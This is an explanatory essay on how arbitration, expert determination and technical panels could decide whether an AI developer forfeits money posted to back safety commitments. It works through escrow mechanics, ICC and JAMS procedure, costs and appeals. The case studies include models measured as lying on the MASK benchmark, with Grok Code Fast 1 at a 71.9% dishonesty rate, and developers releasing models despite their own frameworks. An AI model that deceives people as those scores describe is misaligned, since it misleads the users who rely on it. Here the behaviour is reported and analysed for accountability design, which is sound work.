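# Arbitration and expert determination as forums for deciding the forfeiture of AI safety bonds

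## What is an AI safety bond, and what must be decided before it is forfeited?

An AI safety bond is money that an AI developer puts up to back a safety promise. The developer promises, for example, not to release a model before outside testers have finished examining it, and then deposits a sum or obtains a bank guarantee. It gets the money back if it keeps the promise and forfeits some or all of it if it doesn't. Builders and mining companies have long posted similar bonds to back promises to finish a bridge or restore a site.

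An escrow holder, a neutral third party such as a bank, keeps the money and pays it out according to the bond's terms. A beneficiary, such as a government, a victims' fund, or a rival developer that made the same promise, has the right to claim the forfeited money, or at least to start the case. The terms define the event or finding that causes forfeiture, called the trigger. They must also name an adjudicator, because the developer and the beneficiary will often disagree about whether the trigger has occurred.

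Suppose a developer has put $50 million in escrow to back its promise about outside testers, and it releases a model while two of the testers are still writing up their results. The beneficiary claims the money. The developer replies that the testing was over and only the paperwork remained. The bank is neither able nor willing to decide who is right, so it waits for a ruling and pays accordingly. The bond's effect therefore depends on the ruling. The deposit becomes a formality if adjudicators almost never find a breach, but developers have good reason not to post bonds if breaches are found too readily.

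### Who could give the ruling

By default, the dispute would go to a court. Judges decide contract cases largely in public, and the loser can usually appeal. Regulators also make such decisions, but they enforce statutes rather than private promises. In AI, statutes and private promises have begun to overlap, because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the maximum penalty under that law at $1 million per violation and OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. A bond could put far more money at stake, and its parties could choose their own adjudicator.

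In arbitration, the parties agree by contract to have a dispute decided privately. One arbitrator, or a tribunal of three, hears evidence and argument and issues an award. The award binds both sides, and courts can set it aside only on narrow grounds. In institutional arbitration, a body such as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) supplies the rules and administers the case.

Expert determination is usually simpler than arbitration. The parties agree in their contract to refer one defined question to a specialist, such as an accountant or an engineer, and to accept the answer. The answer binds them as a term of the contract, like the price, and is not an arbitral award.

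A standing technical panel is a group of specialists whom the parties appoint before any dispute exists, to rule on questions as they arise. Large construction projects use such panels, and the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft provided for an expert panel to verify any claim to have reached artificial general intelligence. The contract determines whether a panel's ruling is final or a first step before arbitration or court.

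### Promises that a bond could back

No AI developer is publicly known to have posted a safety bond. Developers have, however, made promises that a bond might secure, mostly in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a key part of these frameworks as "if-then commitments": for instance, if tests find that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy biological or chemical weapons, the developer will add security measures, deployment controls and monitoring. These commitments already have roughly the form of a trigger for forfeiture.

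Many of the promises, however, are too weak to secure with a bond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. The wording of the policies is part of the reason. Meta clearly commits to stop if its mitigations fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise depends on what other models can already do. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Leaving the system running would not breach that statement, so a bond securing such a statement would never be forfeited.

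Developers also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic once committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. According to Gallagher, the company dropped its core commitment to pause in February 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such documents, quotes the older wording beside newer text, under which Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An adjudicator applying the newer sentence would have to rule on what the company believed. A bond would also have to specify which version of the framework applies, because otherwise the developer could escape forfeiture by editing it.

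The voluntary White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is another candidate, though an earlier set of White House pledges suggests that it would need a lot of drafting first. To score companies on those earlier pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to turn each one into something checkable. One pledge was to establish or join a forum through which companies could "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards" for safety. A company passes the corresponding test if it established or joined a forum dedicated to developing standards. That is a reasonable reading of the pledge, but it is much easier to satisfy because a company can pass without adopting any standard. The choice of wording matters little for a scorecard, but it could decide a dispute over whether a company forfeits its deposit.

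### What the existing proposals leave open

Several proposals resemble a safety bond. They differ in who loses the money, and most include little detail about who decides whether the trigger has been met.

"AI risk bonds" adapt the catastrophe bond, an instrument from disaster insurance. Investors put up capital, which sits in escrow and earns them a high yield; if a defined bad outcome occurs, the capital compensates victims. The developer that issues the bond writes its own trigger before the sale. Accredited auditors then rate both the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors demand a higher yield where the trigger looks vague or the developer careless. This market pressure might well produce clearer triggers, which would reduce the number of disputes. But the scheme assigns the auditors only the rating, not the later ruling on whether the trigger has been met. Someone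 must still decide the remaining disputes, in which both sides have money at stake, since investors keep their capital only if the event did not happen.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) describes a similar instrument in more detail. It prices the developer's yearly payment at 10–14% of the sum insured, based on a guess that annual expected losses are 2%, and estimates that five large developers could together support $350–500 million of cover. It also compares three kinds of trigger. Court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A "parametric" trigger, an objectively measurable event such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set threshold, would be fast, but someone must specify in advance which events reliably indicate catastrophe. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid disputes over which company was at fault but would weaken each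 company's incentive to be careful. As a compromise, the paper suggests moving funds into escrow when a specified technical failure is detected and paying them out once a court has confirmed liability.

So in that design a court makes the final decision. The design doesn't specify who certifies the detection, and a false alarm at that stage would already tie up investors' capital. The larger difference from a safety bond is that in both schemes investors bear the loss, the developer pays something like an insurance premium, and harm or liability for harm triggers the payout. A safety bond takes the developer's own money, and can take it for a broken promise that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

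*Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how people affected by AI agents might share in authorising them, is closer on the first point. The party that deploys an agent posts a bond and loses it in proportion to "verified harm". In return, its liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. The payoff formula takes verification as given, and the deployer's incentives are only as good as that verification.

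*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the effect of punishing unsafe teams only if they had promised to be careful. In its race model, a team that skips safety precautions moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but risks, with probability *p*, a disaster that wipes out its gains. When *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), skipping precautions prevails among the competing teams, although everyone would be better off if all were careful. For *s* = 1.5, the value in most of the paper's simulations, this range is a 33% to 78% chance of disaster. Below this range, risk-taking is also better for the group, so punishing every risk-taker does harm.

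Han and colleagues propose letting teams choose whether to promise each other safety, and sanctioning only those that promise and then cheat. In the simulations, this made teams safer inside the band without suppressing risk-taking below it. When sanctioning hurt the punisher too much relative to the harm it did to the cheat, some teams that promised safety and ignored it survived. This is probably the best theoretical argument for attaching a penalty to a voluntary commitment, but it applies only in part to bonds. In the model, the other team or an outside institution imposes the sanction, and the cheat loses speed rather than money. More importantly for the choice of forum, everyone in the model knows who broke a promise. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could secure compliance in practice, but somebody would then have to find out whether there was a breach, a step the model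 omits, and might get it wrong.

### Four questions inside one finding

A finding of breach combines the answers to four questions: what happened, what a measurement shows, what the commitment means, and how much money is forfeited. These questions need different evidence and, quite possibly, different adjudicators.

Deciding whether a developer broke its safety framework can require establishing facts or interpreting the framework's wording. Gallagher describes a dispute of each kind from February 2026. In the first, Google updated its "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said the mode ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher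 that the update had been running on a new model. Anyone with access to Google's records could check. In the second dispute, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity capability and released it without safeguards that, on a plain reading, its framework required for that class. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity. Records would not resolve this dispute, because the parties disagree about what the wording means. "No independent body exists to resolve disputes like this before a model ships," Gallagher writes.

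A deployment rule from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, makes a better test case because it contains a number. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 20, 2025) makes "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" the company's criterion for deploying a system. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. A model can be wrong without lying, and it lies when it contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true. In one item, reproduced in the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A separate, neutral prompt establishes what the model believes about mammoths in San Diego, and the model has lied if its answer to the tourist conflicts with that belief.

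xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which came out six days after the date on the framework, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. If one accepts the company's own figures, there is no doubt that xAI ran the test on the final release version and made the model available. The score is also clearly above the limit, by more than a dozen standard errors if the test had 1,000 questions, the number xAI used for a later model.

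The dispute is about what the rule means. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the model card never mentions the threshold. xAI wrote there that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", because it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. This is a weak reading of the rule, because the LessWrong post points out that the criterion applies "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case", and xAI concedes in the card that the model can be used for general chat.

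Yet xAI could argue that a coding model falls within an exception in the framework's closing section. There xAI reserves the possibility that, "for a particular modality and/or type of release", expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The beneficiary would reply that an exception this wide would leave the rule with no effect, and that xAI never announced it was using the exception. The beneficiary seems to have the stronger argument, but some adjudicators might disagree.

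Grok 4.1 Thinking, released that November, turns the difficulty around. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) its dishonesty rate is 49%, against 46% for the version that answers without reasoning first. The rule clearly covers a general-purpose chat model, and 49% is less than half. But xAI used 1,000 questions. If one treats them as a random sample of the questions one might have asked, the standard error of the score, the typical size of its chance error, is

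√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 52%. A model whose true rate was exactly 50%, and which therefore failed the criterion, would score 49% or lower about one time in four. Telling 49% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take some 9,600 questions, while *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) puts the size of MASK at just "over 1,500".

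Whether this matters depends, again, on the wording. If "dishonesty rate on MASK" means the test score, xAI complied. If it means the model's underlying tendency to lie, which the test only estimates, the result proves neither breach nor compliance. The party with the burden of proof would then lose, whether that is a beneficiary who must prove a breach or a developer that must prove compliance. The drafters of a bond could avoid the problem with one sentence that says which meaning they intend or sets the trigger at a score that leaves room for error.

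They would also have to define the score. xAI counts a lie only where the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so evasions and refusals count in the model's favour. The LessWrong post cites results for an older model, Grok 2, of 63% lies, 14% honest answers, and 23% evasions and similar responses. Excluding the last group from the denominator raises the dishonesty rate from 63% to 82%. Errors in running a test can also affect the result. While evaluating Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had run a separate multilingual test of refusals only in English for earlier models. An adjudicator who accepts the developer's figures without checking them would also accept such errors.

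Both the test and the limit then changed. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, still had the 50% limit. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. By June 30 the limit was gone, and under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", a version that no longer counts a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The company now treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

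The new grading may well be an improvement. A model that plays a zoo's marketing assistant on request is arguably not deceiving anyone, and a commenter on the LessWrong post had mocked the mammoth question for much the same reason. But even a sound correction to a test can move a score across a forfeiture threshold, so a bond that uses a benchmark has to specify the version, the grading method, and who may update them.

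xAI attached no money to its rule, so its example doesn't help in setting the amount forfeited. The bond's terms could tie forfeiture to harm, as *Resourced Authority* does. The developer of a coding model that scored 71.9% and caused no traceable damage would then lose nothing, however plainly the model had missed the limit. The terms could instead let the forfeited share grow with the size of the breach, which requires a finer judgment from the adjudicator but makes a small error less expensive. Or they could take the whole deposit for any breach, which is the simplest rule to write but depends most on the measurement. In a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between 49% and 50% is ten answers, and those ten could decide whether the developer loses the entire $50 million.

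## How would institutional arbitration decide whether a developer broke its commitment?

Suppose the $50 million bond in the earlier example of unfinished outside testing names a victims' fund as the beneficiary and requires disputes to go to institutional arbitration. The fund claims the money. An institution such as the ICC or the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) will appoint the arbitrators if the parties cannot agree on them, collect the fees and keep the case moving. The steps for a dispute about a language model are much the same as for one about a power station.

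### The clause, the beneficiary and the bank

Most drafters start from an institution's model clause. *International Commercial Arbitration*, a general introduction to the subject, reproduces the LCIA's version, which covers "any dispute arising out of or in connection with this contract" and leaves blanks for the number of arbitrators, the seat, the language and the governing law. Drafters still make mistakes. Born and Salas, in *Procedural Autonomy Under the New York Convention*, mention clauses that name an institution that never existed or give no way of choosing a tribunal. They also discuss two disputes in which a court disagreed with the institution about how many arbitrators its own rules required. Such a disagreement can lead a court to refuse to enforce the award. A safety bond should therefore use a standard arbitration clause, and its drafters should put their effort into defining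 the trigger for forfeiture.

Arbitrators get their powers from the parties' consent. *International Commercial Arbitration* notes that, unlike judges, they generally cannot order outsiders to join a case. This matters more for a safety bond than for an ordinary contract, because the people the promise protects usually haven't signed it. A rival developer, or an employee who knows that the testing was unfinished, may have good evidence of a breach, but that evidence doesn't give either of them the right to start an arbitration. The bond therefore has to name the beneficiary, give it the right to claim the deposit and bind it to the arbitration clause, most simply by having it sign. If the beneficiary is a fund that doesn't exist yet, a trustee could sign on its behalf.

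Adding a party later is possible but awkward. Under the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules*, an arbitration agreement must bind the new party too, and once any arbitrator is in place, the new party must accept the tribunal and the tribunal must agree to admit it. JAMS (2024), a large American arbitration provider, has a looser rule for AI disputes: the arbitrator weighs all the circumstances and decides whether a third party may join. A third party admitted this way would still have to show that a term of the bond entitles it to money. Where a bond names several beneficiaries, the ICC can merge their claims into one case if they all rely on the same arbitration agreement, which prevents two tribunals from reaching opposite conclusions about the same release.

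An award binds the parties to the arbitration, and a bank that merely holds the deposit is not one of them. The bank could sign the arbitration clause, which would let the tribunal give it orders directly, but it might well refuse to become a party to disputes between others. Alternatively, an escrow agreement could require the bank to pay when it receives a certified copy of the final award.

The ICC gives certified copies of the award only to the parties, so the winner has to take one to the bank. The JAMS AI rules require the parties to keep the award confidential. They make exceptions for court proceedings and legal duties, but none plainly covers giving the award to a bank, so a bond under those rules should permit that. The escrow agreement should also specify whether the bank pays at once or waits until the loser can no longer challenge the award in court. If it pays at once and a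 court later annuls the award, the developer has to recover $50 million from a fund that may already have spent it.

### Starting the case and freezing the money

The fund begins by sending the ICC a $5,000 filing fee and a request that describes the dispute, the arbitration agreement and the sum it wants. The developer has 30 days to answer and can ask for more time. If it ignores the request, the case goes ahead without it.

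The ICC then asks each side to pay half of an advance on the costs. If the developer doesn't pay its half, the ICC can invite the fund to pay both halves, and if the money doesn't arrive, the ICC can treat the claim as withdrawn. The tribunal may eventually order the loser to reimburse these costs, but that doesn't help a beneficiary that can't afford the advance. A sensible bond would set aside part of the deposit, or a separate sum, for the claimant's costs.

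If the clause doesn't fix the number of arbitrators, the ICC appoints one unless it thinks the dispute warrants three. If there are three, each side nominates one and the ICC normally appoints the president. The ICC has to consider candidates' experience and expertise, but it doesn't promise to appoint anyone who understands model evaluations. JAMS comes closer to such a promise in AI disputes because, subject to availability, it lists only candidates it has approved for technical disputes. When the parties cannot agree, it sends them a list of at least five candidates for a sole arbitrator, or ten for a panel. Each side strikes out two or three names and ranks the rest.

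Forming a tribunal took around three months on average even in the ICC's expedited cases, most of which have only one arbitrator, according to Mondaq's *A Faster Path to Resolution*. If the developer's promise expires in the meantime, the bank may have to return the deposit before anyone has read the claim. The fund could therefore ask for an emergency arbitrator. For a fee of $50,000, the ICC normally appoints one within two days, and that arbitrator must issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. The fund can also request a preliminary order before the developer learns of the application. The fund must file its full request for arbitration within ten days of applying for the emergency arbitrator, unless that arbitrator allows longer.

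Applications for emergency orders fail more often than they succeed. Of the 25 orders that ICC (2026) reports for 2025, 15 dismissed the application, six granted it in full and four granted it in part. An order also has two weaknesses for escrow. It reaches only those whom the arbitration agreement appears to bind, which may leave out the bank. Unless the tribunal decides otherwise, it also lapses when the tribunal issues its final award, which is when the bank is about to pay.

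The parties can avoid most of this by requiring in the escrow agreement that, once the bank receives notice of a claim, it hold the deposit until there is an award or a settlement. But a beneficiary with a hopeless claim could then freeze $50 million too. Early dismissal helps with this problem, since an ICC tribunal may dismiss a claim that is "manifestly without merit" without hearing the full case.

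### Getting evidence out of the developer

The developer holds nearly all the evidence. In the example, the fund would want the release logs and the messages in which staff discussed whether the testers had finished. An ICC tribunal can summon any party to provide additional evidence at any time, but the ICC rules leave the details to the tribunal. The JAMS rules for AI cases are more specific and require document requests to be limited to directly relevant material and to a reasonable time period and set of people. Requests may not ask for "all documents directly or indirectly related to" a subject. Before the hearing, each side may question one witness from the other side under oath, and more if the arbitrator agrees.

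These limits keep costs down, but they favour the developer, which already knows what happened, while the fund has to ask for the right documents without having seen the files. The fund's best protection may be the arbitrator's power to punish evasion. A JAMS arbitrator can draw adverse inferences from missing evidence and, in extreme cases, decide an issue against a party that won't cooperate. The testers are outsiders to the arbitration, so whether an arbitrator can subpoena them depends on the applicable law. It would be simpler for their contracts to require them to testify.

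Some disputes would depend on facts about the model itself. JAMS published its AI rules in April 2024 and revised them that June. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* observes that they are in many respects identical to JAMS's ordinary rules. The important differences include access to AI systems. The June version applies when the parties choose it and, by default, to AI-related disputes at JAMS when they have specified no other rules.

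Under these rules, a developer makes its software, models and training data available only to one or more experts, who examine them in a secured environment that the developer sets up and may not remove anything from it. A protective order, which restricts who may see confidential evidence, applies automatically unless the parties agree on another. According to JD Supra's *JAMS unveils new arbitration rules for artificial intelligence disputes*, the order lets a party restrict sensitive commercial information to the other side's lawyers. The fund's staff might therefore never see the evidence that decided their claim.

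To check compliance with xAI's old limit on dishonesty, an expert would enter xAI's environment, run the MASK test on the model and count the lies. The expert would first need to confirm that this was the model released to the public, and not a later version that lies less. If the score were as close to the limit as 49%, a proper test might need thousands of questions, and the rules don't specify who writes them or who pays for the computing. A literal ban on removing information would also conflict with the expert's job of reporting a score. An arbitrator could settle all of this, but it would take some weeks, with an argument at every step. A bond could settle it beforehand by requiring the developer to keep an unaltered copy of each released version, deposit a digital fingerprint of it with the escrow holder, and let an expert take the test results away.

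Each side may also hire its own experts, who would probably disagree about, for example, whether an evasive answer belongs in the denominator. An ICC tribunal can then appoint its own expert after consulting the parties, who may question that expert at a hearing. A JAMS arbitrator, by contrast, designates someone to inspect an AI system only if both parties ask, so a developer that expects its own experts to prevail can withhold its consent. The arbitrator may change this procedure for good cause, but the parties can avoid relying on that by recording their joint request in the bond.

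Using a neutral expert is also risky, because three lawyers who can't follow the statistics may simply adopt the expert's answer, leaving the parties with one specialist's opinion after paying for a tribunal.

### The hearing and the award

Any party to an ICC case can insist on a hearing, which is private. Witnesses and experts answer questions in person or by video. The tribunal then decides by majority, or the president decides alone if there is no majority. The tribunal must give reasons in its award.

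In the example, the tribunal would have to explain in its reasons when testing ends: when the testers stop probing the model, or when they deliver their findings. The developer would argue that only paperwork remained. The fund would reply that the promise was pointless if the developer could release the model before anyone had told it what the testers found. The tribunal would look at the bond's wording, the testers' contracts and perhaps how the developer had handled earlier releases. It may decide by its own sense of fairness, rather than the chosen law, only if the parties have given it that power. An ICC tribunal that found a trivial breach of an all-or-nothing bond therefore could not halve the forfeiture just because the full sum seemed harsh, unless the bond or the governing law allowed it.

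JAMS offers a procedure that might suit bonds with a sliding scale. Each side proposes a figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, which discourages extreme demands. However, when the arbitrator knows the figures, the award comes without written reasons. This makes the procedure a poor choice for the first rulings on a new kind of promise, because neither the developer nor anyone else bound by the bond would learn what the promise required.

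The ICC adds a check that other forms of private decision often lack. Its International Court of Arbitration, which administers cases but doesn't decide them, reviews every award in draft. In 2025 it approved 607 drafts, all but 12 of them subject to points for the arbitrators to consider, and it sent 67 drafts back for further work before approval. The court can require changes of form, but it can only draw the arbitrators' attention to problems of substance, and they can keep a conclusion that the court thinks is wrong.

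### Time and cost

LCIA's *Facts and Figures* (2024) covers 616 cases that reached a final award between January 2017 and May 2024. Its data, the ICC's figures and the deadlines in the various rules together give a fair idea of how long a forfeiture claim might take.

| Procedure | Duration or deadline |
|---|---|
| ICC, cases ending in 2025 | Median 23 months, average 27 |
| LCIA, all claims | Median 20 months |
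| LCIA, claims above $100 million | Median of almost three years |
| ICC, expedited | Six months from the first case management conference |
| ICC, highly expedited | Three months from the first case management conference |
| JAMS, AI rules | About five and a half months from the preliminary conference, plus the hearing |

The JAMS figure is the sum of three limits: 75 days for gathering factual evidence, 60 more until the hearing starts, and 30 from the close of the hearing to the award. The arbitrator can extend the first two for good cause and can also extend the third. The ICC and LCIA medians measure how long actual cases took, so they deserve more weight than any deadline.

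If a beneficiary had filed a claim over Grok Code Fast 1 when xAI released it in August 2025, an ICC case of median length, about two years, would produce an award around July 2027. That is a year after xAI dropped the limit from its framework. The money would still change hands, but too late to affect that release and probably several later ones.

The LCIA found that arbitrators took about four months to write an award after the last submissions, with little variation by size of claim. It attributes most of the extra time in large cases to the parties. CMS's *LCIA publishes latest costs and duration analysis* partly disagrees, because the parties may be waiting for the tribunal to rule on jurisdiction or document requests. A bond dispute could easily require both kinds of ruling.

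The ICC's expedited procedures have a fairly good record on speed, but in simpler disputes than one over a safety bond. The six-month procedure applies automatically only to disputes of up to $4 million under new agreements, though the parties to a larger bond can choose it. Of the 130 awards under this procedure in 2025, 65% arrived on or around the deadline and 37 were more than a month late. A claim that depends on a developer's internal records and a disputed test score needs both document production and expert evidence. According to Mondaq, of 461 expedited cases with a final award, 96 had a document production phase and only 26, or about 6%, had expert evidence. The newer three-month procedure leaves even less time for either, and it bars adding parties or merging cases, so it is a bad match for a bond with several beneficiaries.

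The institution's charges are small compared with the sum at stake. On the ICC's current scale, a $50 million claim before three arbitrators costs between about $315,000 and $967,000 in arbitrators' fees and administrative expenses, or 0.6% to 1.9% of the deposit. With a sole arbitrator under the expedited scale, the total would be between $175,000 and $350,000. The LCIA mostly charges by the hour and reports a median cost of $117,653, but half of its claims with a stated value were for $4.6 million or less. None of these figures includes the parties' own lawyers and experts. The LCIA says that institutional and tribunal costs are generally a small proportion of what the parties spend, so a beneficiary can expect to pay several times the official charges.

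### If the tribunal gets it wrong

After an award, a party to an ICC arbitration has 30 days to ask the tribunal to correct a clerical or arithmetical error or rule on a claim it overlooked, but can't ask it to reconsider its decision. The losing party can challenge the award in the courts of the seat, but they will typically consider only whether the parties had agreed to arbitrate the dispute, whether the arbitrators were impartial and stayed within their powers, and whether each side had a fair chance to present its case. They don't normally review whether the decision was correct. The Federal Arbitration Act, the main US arbitration statute, or state law governs such challenges to JAMS awards.

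In a dispute over Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% dishonesty score, a court might annul the award if the tribunal refused to let xAI's statistician testify. If the tribunal heard the testimony but misunderstood the standard error, the award and the forfeiture would almost certainly stand.

Some countries allow appeals in certain circumstances, but the ICC's rules treat the parties as having waived "any form of recourse insofar as such waiver can validly be made". Drafters who want a judge to have the final say on what a safety commitment means could therefore unknowingly give up the right to appeal by choosing the ICC's rules.

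The size of the sum is a weaker argument for allowing appeals than it seems, because companies regularly accept unappealable rulings on similar amounts. The average amount in dispute in new ICC cases in 2025 was just over $50 million, the same as in the example, although the median was only $5 million. Appeals would also help the richer side, since each extra stage costs a developer relatively less than it costs a victims' fund. They would keep the deposit in escrow for longer, and a penalty that arrives after four or five years deters less than one that arrives after two. Appeal judges would not necessarily understand a benchmark better than arbitrators whom the parties chose for the purpose.

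A better objection is that the question is new. Construction and energy disputes make up 43% of new ICC cases, and lawyers have argued over the wording of such contracts for generations. There is no comparable body of decisions on when a model's testing is complete or whether "dishonesty rate" means a score or a tendency. An early tribunal could easily choose a reading that most later ones would reject. In a court system, an appeal would correct the mistake and publicly settle what the words mean. A confidential award does neither, so if several developers had copied the same bond, the next tribunal could repeat the error or contradict it without knowing about the first case.

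A rough calculation suggests that some form of appeal could pay for itself. If tribunals wrongly order forfeiture of a $50 million bond in one of ten contested claims, the developer's expected loss from such errors is $5 million per claim. An appeal that reduced those errors by a fifth, net of correct rulings it wrongly reversed, would save the developer $1 million on average, slightly more than the ICC's maximum charge for the entire first round. The one-in-ten error rate is only an assumption, and lawyers' fees could use up the saving, as they almost certainly would with a $2 million bond.

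The case for making a decision on a large bond completely final is weak while the commitments are new, but an appeal doesn't have to go to court. JAMS offers an optional appeal to a second private panel if all parties agree in writing. The bond should include that agreement from the start, because a party that has just won $50 million has no reason to sign it. The bond could also limit the appeal to the meaning of the commitment and leave the first tribunal's findings of fact in place, which would spare the parties a second round of witnesses and inspections while the money is held in escrow.

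## How does binding expert determination differ from arbitration?

An arbitral tribunal chooses between two parties' cases, whereas an expert answers a question. Suppose a bond backs a limit on dishonesty like the one xAI used to have. The contract could name an independent testing laboratory to determine the released model's score on a specified version of the MASK test. The laboratory would obtain the model from the developer, run the test, grade the answers and send a certificate to both sides and the bank. If the score was 50% or higher, the bank would pay the beneficiary without anyone having to file a claim or attend a hearing.

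The process can be this simple because an expert owes the parties few of an arbitrator's duties. An arbitrator must give each side a fair chance to present its case and decide on the evidence and arguments they present. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an expert can investigate alone, rely on professional knowledge and consider points that neither side raised. In a 1910 US Supreme Court case, which the Delaware judge Laster recounts in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (2018), the city of Omaha had agreed to buy a waterworks at a price that a panel of engineers would set. The engineers examined the company's books with nobody from the city present, which would have invalidated an arbitration award. The court let the valuation stand because the parties had chosen the engineers for their own judgment and there was no evidence of bad faith.

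The parties can use the contract to give an expert any of an arbitrator's duties. In *Penton*, a dispute over tax benefits after the sale of a company, the contract allowed each side one written presentation and one reply. The accountant deciding the dispute had to give written reasons within 45 days and could not hear testimony.

Experts get little help from the courts, however. The Commonwealth's *Expert Determination*, a chapter in a manual on international commercial disputes, notes that English courts can appoint an arbitrator, make witnesses attend and order the preservation of evidence, but have no such statutory powers to help an expert. If the developer refused to hand over the model, the laboratory could not force it to, and the beneficiary would have to sue for breach of contract. A bond could avoid the need to sue by treating a refusal as a failed test.

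The bond should also name an appointing authority, a neutral body that picks the expert if the parties can't agree. The ICC and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators both offer this service. Under the ICC's 2003 rules for experts, which the Commonwealth describes, the ICC could also administer the whole process. The expert listed the issues, gave the parties a chance to be heard and wrote a report. But the findings were binding only if the parties wanted them to be, so a bond that only adopted those rules might have produced a non-binding opinion. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has its own rules for expert determination, which parties to intellectual property contracts can adopt instead of inventing a procedure.

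Some legal systems also protect arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions but leave experts liable for professional negligence. A laboratory that charges a modest fee to run a benchmark will probably refuse the work unless both sides promise not to sue it over a $50 million forfeiture.

### Filling a blank or settling a dispute

Sometimes a contract leaves a term for an expert to fill in. The parties to a long-term gas contract, for example, may let an expert choose the index that sets the price, and that choice becomes part of the contract. At other times the parties are already in dispute and want the expert to decide who is right.

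A laboratory's certificate could either supply a figure that the bond leaves open or settle a dispute, depending on how the parties draft the bond. If forfeiture depends on "the score that the laboratory certifies within 30 days of release", the certificate supplies the figure, and the laboratory issues one for every model whether or not anyone complains. If the laboratory becomes involved only when the beneficiary challenges the developer's own figure, it is settling a dispute. Routine certification seems better for a safety bond because it doesn't rely on the beneficiary to notice a breach. A foreign court is also more likely to uphold it.

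Legal systems fall roughly into four groups in their treatment of experts' decisions:

- The most supportive systems, including England's, enforce decisions that fill blanks and decisions that settle disputes, on questions of law as well as fact.
- Others recognise experts only in part. They may let an expert fill a blank but not settle a dispute, or may accept only findings of fact.
- In some countries, courts have so little experience with experts' decisions that nobody can predict what they would do.
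- In hostile systems, a court may treat the clause as void because it takes a dispute away from the courts.

The law of the country where a party seeks enforcement matters as well as the law that governs the contract, because a court in a country hostile to expert determination might refuse to enforce a decision that is valid where the expert made it. The parties to a bond can reduce this risk by choosing the law of a supportive country and keeping the deposit there. The bank then pays on the expert's certificate, and the beneficiary may never have to collect from the developer. If it does, it must sue on the contract, because an expert's decision is not an award under the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing arbitration awards abroad.

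### Where experts already decide

Most of the recent American cases come from company sales. The price often depends on figures that nobody knows until later, such as the company's working capital at closing or its profit in the following year, and an accounting firm settles disagreements about them. Oil companies that share a field may ask an expert to recalculate their shares as they learn more about the rock. Contracts for crude oil and petroleum products commonly make an inspector's certificate of quantity and quality final unless there is fraud or manifest error, according to Hill Dickinson's *Court finds expert determination not binding due to manifest errors*. *Manifest Error in Expert Determination*, by the law firm Ashurst, reports that parties increasingly use experts for more complex and valuable disputes too.

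In most of these settings, the expert belongs to a profession with settled methods. Accountants apply published accounting standards, and fuel inspectors use numbered test procedures. AI evaluators have far fewer settled methods. The MASK test is fairly precise for an AI evaluation, but xAI still changed how it counts a lie. An expert deciding on a safety bond would therefore need far more detailed instructions than an accountant usually gets.

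### When a mistaken answer is binding in England

In English courts, under the rule from *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, an expert's decision is not binding if the expert departed from the instructions in a material respect, for example by answering the wrong question. Otherwise, unless there was fraud, the decision generally binds the parties even if the expert made a mistake, as Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)* explains.

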